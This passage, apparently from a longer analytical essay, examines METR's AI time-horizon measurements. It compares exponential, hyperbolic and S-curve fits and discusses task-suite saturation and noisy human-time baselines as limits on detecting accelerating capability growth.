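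AI companies have more detailed data. Anthropic has divided its model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. Tadepalli couldn't use these data in place of METR's task lengths because Anthropic published only the overall shares.

Speeding up research, even by a large factor, would speed up the time horizon's growth by less, because part of that growth comes directly from compute. If algorithms improved twice as fast and compute grew as before, algorithms' 46% share implies the doubling time would fall from four months to 2.7. If they improved four times as fast, it would fall to 1.7 months. In either case, growth would be exponential again once the new pace settled. For doubling times to keep shrinking, AI would have to speed up research by more and more.

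## What the measured curves can and cannot show

If AI were increasingly speeding up its own development, METR's line would keep bending upwards on a logarithmic chart. The line did steepen around 2024, but the choice of tasks or a one-time increase in the growth rate could also explain that. The measurements also become unreliable just where these explanations would start to predict different horizons.

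### The METR series

The table gives 50% horizons on METR's enlarged suite for models that were at or near the frontier when they were released.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 3 to 10 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
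| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | added May 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

The first six rows come from January 2026, when METR also calculated doubling times for three starting years. For the longest period, it reused the original suite's results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because it hadn't retested those models.

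| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its success curves caused by a penalty on steep slopes. The penalty raised the 50% horizon for strong models and lowered it for weak ones, which made the trend look slightly too steep. The correction for recent models was up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 320 minutes to 293. An error of that size hardly affects a six-year trend, but it matters more for detecting a bend in the last two years.

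The series also has gaps because METR doesn't test every leading model. By August 2026, it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. Given METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours, the series stops being informative at roughly Mythos Preview.

### Three explanations for the bend

Doubling times that get shorter with a later starting year could come from superexponential growth, or from the horizon switching once from a slow exponential to a faster one. The two should differ after the switch, because only superexponential growth would keep accelerating.

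As a rough check, the first table shows the horizon rising twelvefold between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from five minutes to an hour, and twelvefold again by Claude Opus 4.6. The first rise took a little over nine months and the second nearly a year, which gives doubling times of about 2.6 and 3.2 months. The main change of pace came earlier. From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the horizon rose by only about half a doubling in 14 months, so a trend that starts in 2024 starts from a low point.

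This slightly favours a switch between two exponentials. The second exponential's doubling time would be 4.9 months if Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon were 5 hours, and 1.9 months if it were 66 hours. So the pace since 2024 could have slowed considerably or sped up.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January 2026 results, adopts the two-exponential explanation. It puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, a doubling time of about 110 days. Like Kokotajlo, its author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies expand reinforcement learning more slowly.

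A third possible explanation is the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although most of the models were the same. METR also found that the trend since 2019 had become slightly less straight. But the revision can't explain the whole bend, because doubling times on the original suite also fell, from 196 days to 109.

Both suites combine very short tasks with much longer ones, and this might produce a bend by itself. The 66 shortest tasks are single steps, while most of the others need many steps. Suppose a model's accuracy per step rises from 95% to 97%. Its success rate on single-step tasks rises by two percentage points, but on 20-step tasks it rises from 36% to 54%. Steady improvement could therefore look slow while models are on the short tasks and fast once they reach the longer ones. Models' total scores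 did start to rise faster once they reached about 25%, roughly where the single-step tasks run out.

Ability may have accelerated during 2025 even if the horizon didn't. The horizon's first twelvefold rise mostly covered the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. The second lay entirely above that stretch, so it probably needed a much larger gain in ability, yet it took only about two months longer.

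### Straight lines, exponentials and hyperbolas

In its original paper, METR fitted a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola to data from models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and reported that the exponential fitted much better than the other two. This is good evidence against linear growth. It is weaker evidence against hyperbolic growth later on, because the data ended soon after growth had sped up.

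METR also rejected an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it saw no sign of growth slowing. The early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

A June 2026 study looked at time horizons when models can't write out their reasoning. An exponential fit the data slightly better than a hyperbola, with an R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) of 0.87 versus 0.82.

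The hyperbola looked much stronger in a post on LessWrong in August 2025. Its author used METR's data up to GPT-5 and fitted the curve:

H = C/(t* − t)^q

Here H is the horizon, t* is the date of the blow-up, and q sets how sharply the curve rises. With q = 1, the hyperbola's mean squared error was a third of the exponential's. Larger values of q gave an even better fit.

| q | Fitted blow-up date |
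|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

Another reader checked the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola by minimising errors in the horizon itself, but the exponential by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon. It then compared the two curves by their errors in the horizon itself, which put the exponential at a disadvantage. When the reader fitted both curves to the horizon itself, the exponential's total error was 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The exponential also did better when the reader fitted both curves to logarithms. The original author agreed and corrected the post.

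The results for larger q should also have been a warning. The hyperbola's fit kept improving until q was about 40. Under the power-law equation, each doubling then takes only 1.7% less time than the last, versus 50% when q is 1. A hyperbola with q = 40, growing at the rate in the reader's exponential fit, would take about 22 years to reach infinity. Over the few years of data, such a curve is almost an exponential. The author had limited q to 3, partly because exponents in similar physical equations are usually close to 1.

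The first three dates in the table have passed. Newsroom America reported on 20 November 2026, five days after the third date, that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

The reader also tried curves that level off or accelerate. A double exponential looked almost the same as the ordinary exponential and had a similar error, but predicted much faster growth. An S-curve had a lower error, partly because it has an extra parameter, and predicted much slower growth.

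### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that an S-curve describes METR's data at least as well as an exponential. They used 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The inflection point of their S-curve, where growth starts to slow, is 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

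This comparison has the same problem as the LessWrong post. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to horizons in minutes, while METR fits its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and a small calculation shows how much the choice of scale matters.

We can compare an S-curve much like theirs with an exponential. The S-curve has the same inflection date as theirs, a ceiling of 220 minutes and an early doubling time of three months. The exponential starts from GPT-2's two-second horizon and doubles every 196 days. The measured horizons in the table come from the original suite.

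| | Measured | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 0.0003 seconds | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 27 seconds | 6.5 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 minutes | 171 minutes | 207 minutes |
| Total squared error in minutes | | 27 | 1,165 |
| Total squared error in doublings | | 170 | 0.13 |

The S-curve fits much better than the exponential when errors are measured in minutes, because the exponential misses the newest model by 34 minutes and the other errors barely affect the comparison. That miss is only about a quarter of a doubling, while the S-curve puts GPT-2 more than 12 doublings too low. The result of a fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last few models, whereas in a fit to logarithms a twofold error counts equally in 2019 and 2025.

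Logarithms suit these data better because the measurement errors are multiplicative. METR (2026) puts its error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the latest models. The confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes, so the exponential's value of 207 minutes is a reasonable match. The interval for GPT-4 runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, far above the S-curve's value of 27 seconds.

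### Testing the S-curves on later models

An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The best horizons on the original suite were around 110 minutes in mid-2025, so the ceiling should be a little under four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out within days of the last model in the data and reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite, although its confidence interval included the ceiling.

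The horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) and Mythos Preview (16 hours) are much harder to reconcile with the simple S-curve, which has failed as a forecast. METR measured both on the enlarged suite, where GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the original, but raising the curve's ceiling by 55% still gives less than six hours.

Ge and colleagues' main proposal is more flexible. It separates a model's basic ability, b, from what it gains by reasoning at length before answering, r:

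h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. Basic ability, b, and reasoning, r, both follow S-curves, and r counts only for models trained to reason. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for b and 6 June 2026 for r. On this account, older methods were yielding smaller gains just as reasoning models arrived, and training models to reason kept the horizon rising.

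The researchers also prove a result about several S-curves multiplied together, with evenly spaced inflection points. Suppose there are three, each growing at the same proportional rate early on. The product grows at three times that rate at first, at twice the rate once one curve has levelled off, and at the single rate once two have, then stops growing when all three have. Its slope on a logarithmic chart can only fall. The fitted model's slope can rise for a while because its second factor, 1 + γ₂r, stays close to 1 until reasoning starts to help. The model could therefore bend upwards around 2024 and later downwards without any lasting superexponential growth.

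This model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. The two forecasts are too close in early 2026 to test against each other, but the horizons of AI models released then suggest that both were too low. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon had doubled every 196 days, the best horizon in February 2026 would have been about three and a half hours, less than a third of Claude Opus 4.6's. The continued growth that METR reported in November is also evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, at least for work that a program can score.

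The model could still hold with a higher ceiling or a third technology. Ge and colleagues say its forecast depends on whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which can't be determined from the data. But the title of their conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is a stronger claim than that argument supports.

### Four curves that fit equally well

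*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* avoids the choice between minutes and logarithms by using successes and failures on individual tasks directly. It uses item response theory, but requires AI ability to follow a chosen curve over time. If that curve is a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially.

The analysis tried four curves on METR's enlarged suite, with models up to GPT-5.2: the straight line, a quadratic (which accelerates), a power law (which can accelerate or slow down), and an S-curve (which levels off). All four predicted the results about equally well, but their forecasts were years apart. The table gives the average forecast date for a 50% horizon of each length, with the 95% range in brackets.

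| Path of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

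The first three average dates differ by ten months for one-month tasks and by more than two and a half years for 125-year tasks. The ranges are also too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

The author also tried a curve with a finite-time blow-up. A Bayesian analysis like this one starts with a prior, the range of values that seem plausible before looking at the data, and the data then narrow or shift that range. METR's results hardly changed the range of blow-up dates, so they gave almost no information about when a blow-up would happen, if it happens at all.

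When the power law was free to bend either way, it bent towards faster growth, which is some evidence against a slowdown. But that result leaves out the oldest models. Adding them produces a visible kink that a single smooth curve fits poorly. A switch between two exponentials would produce such a kink, but the analysis didn't include fitting a curve with one.

The earlier comparison based on Akaike weights was similarly undecided about the 50% horizon.

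### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have also risen faster since April 2024, by about 15 points a year, around 90% faster than before. Because the index tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, a single change from one straight line to a steeper one corresponds to a switch from one exponential to a faster one in the time horizon.

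Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three measures but not in a fourth, WeirdML. The three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. WeirdML doesn't let models use external tools, and recent training has focused less on work without them. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which could easily be too little to reveal a change of pace.

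The agreement between the index and METR's horizon is weaker evidence than it seems, because both may have the same flaw. Many of the benchmarks added since 2024 test coding, mathematics and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. The newer benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, so they separate recent models more sharply. Steady progress could then appear to speed up on the index for much the same reason as on METR's suite.

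A second speed-up may have followed. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress on the index had been roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The case depends heavily on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Thezvi accepts that the data from public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change.

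Two increases in slope within about two years would fit superexponential growth better than one does. But the evidence for the second comes from one company over about a year, and METR's horizons can't confirm it. A horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would grow by November to about 57 hours with a four-month doubling time, or about 270 hours with a two-month one. The longest task in METR's enlarged suite takes 30 hours, so both horizons would be beyond the suite's range.

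### What longer tasks would add

METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Few hard tasks remain, so a handful can move the newest points on the chart. When METR left out the tasks whose contents are public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four research engineering problems from RE-Bench explained most of the drop. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved them between 0% and 50% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%.

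Anthropic said it hadn't trained on these tasks, and METR thought the results looked genuine. Claude Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. But these four tasks would have less influence in a suite with more long tasks of other kinds.

Longer tasks would also help distinguish the competing curves. Suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours and first doubles in four months. On an exponential curve, every later doubling also takes four months. On a faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling might take 8% less time than the one before, as in the AI Futures model with steady growth in effective compute.

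| Months later | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 8% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 96 hours | 117 hours |
| 20 | 384 hours | about 840 hours |
| 25 | about 910 hours | about 3,800 hours |

After a year, the two horizons differ by about 20%, far less than METR's usual error. If the error bars extend a factor of two in each direction, they overlap until the horizons differ by a factor of about four. That takes 25 months, when one horizon is more than five working months and the other is nearly two working years. Averaging over many models might distinguish the curves sooner by reducing the random error, but the reduction would be smaller than the number of models suggests because they all attempt the same tasks.

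A sharper acceleration would be easier to detect. If each doubling took 15% less time than the last, the accelerating curve would be four times as high as the exponential one after about 17 months. To measure that gap, METR would still need tasks lasting many weeks or months, and some that the best models still fail.

### What better baselines would add

Adding long tasks doesn't help much if nobody knows how long they take. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest estimates are particularly likely to be too high. If researchers guess the lengths of many eight-hour tasks, they will guess 16 hours for some of them, and those tasks will be listed among the longest in the suite.

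The noise affects the shape of the trend as well as its height. METR's attempt to remove it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes but had little effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5. With that figure, the second of the two twelvefold rises becomes less than eightfold, and its doubling time lengthens from 3.2 months to 3.9. The correction is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. A simpler check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

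Several timed attempts per task would reduce this uncertainty, because averaging them evens out much of the difference between people. They would help most with the 26 tasks in the enlarged suite that are eight hours or longer and have only estimated times. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, more attempts by the same people wouldn't fix the resulting bias, but randomly assigning people to tasks within their field would.

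Better baselines could also show whether the relationship between human time and AI difficulty stays straight beyond a day. If it flattened there, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, the horizon would rise sharply even if the pace of AI progress stayed the same. METR's November update includes much longer tasks, but Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates.
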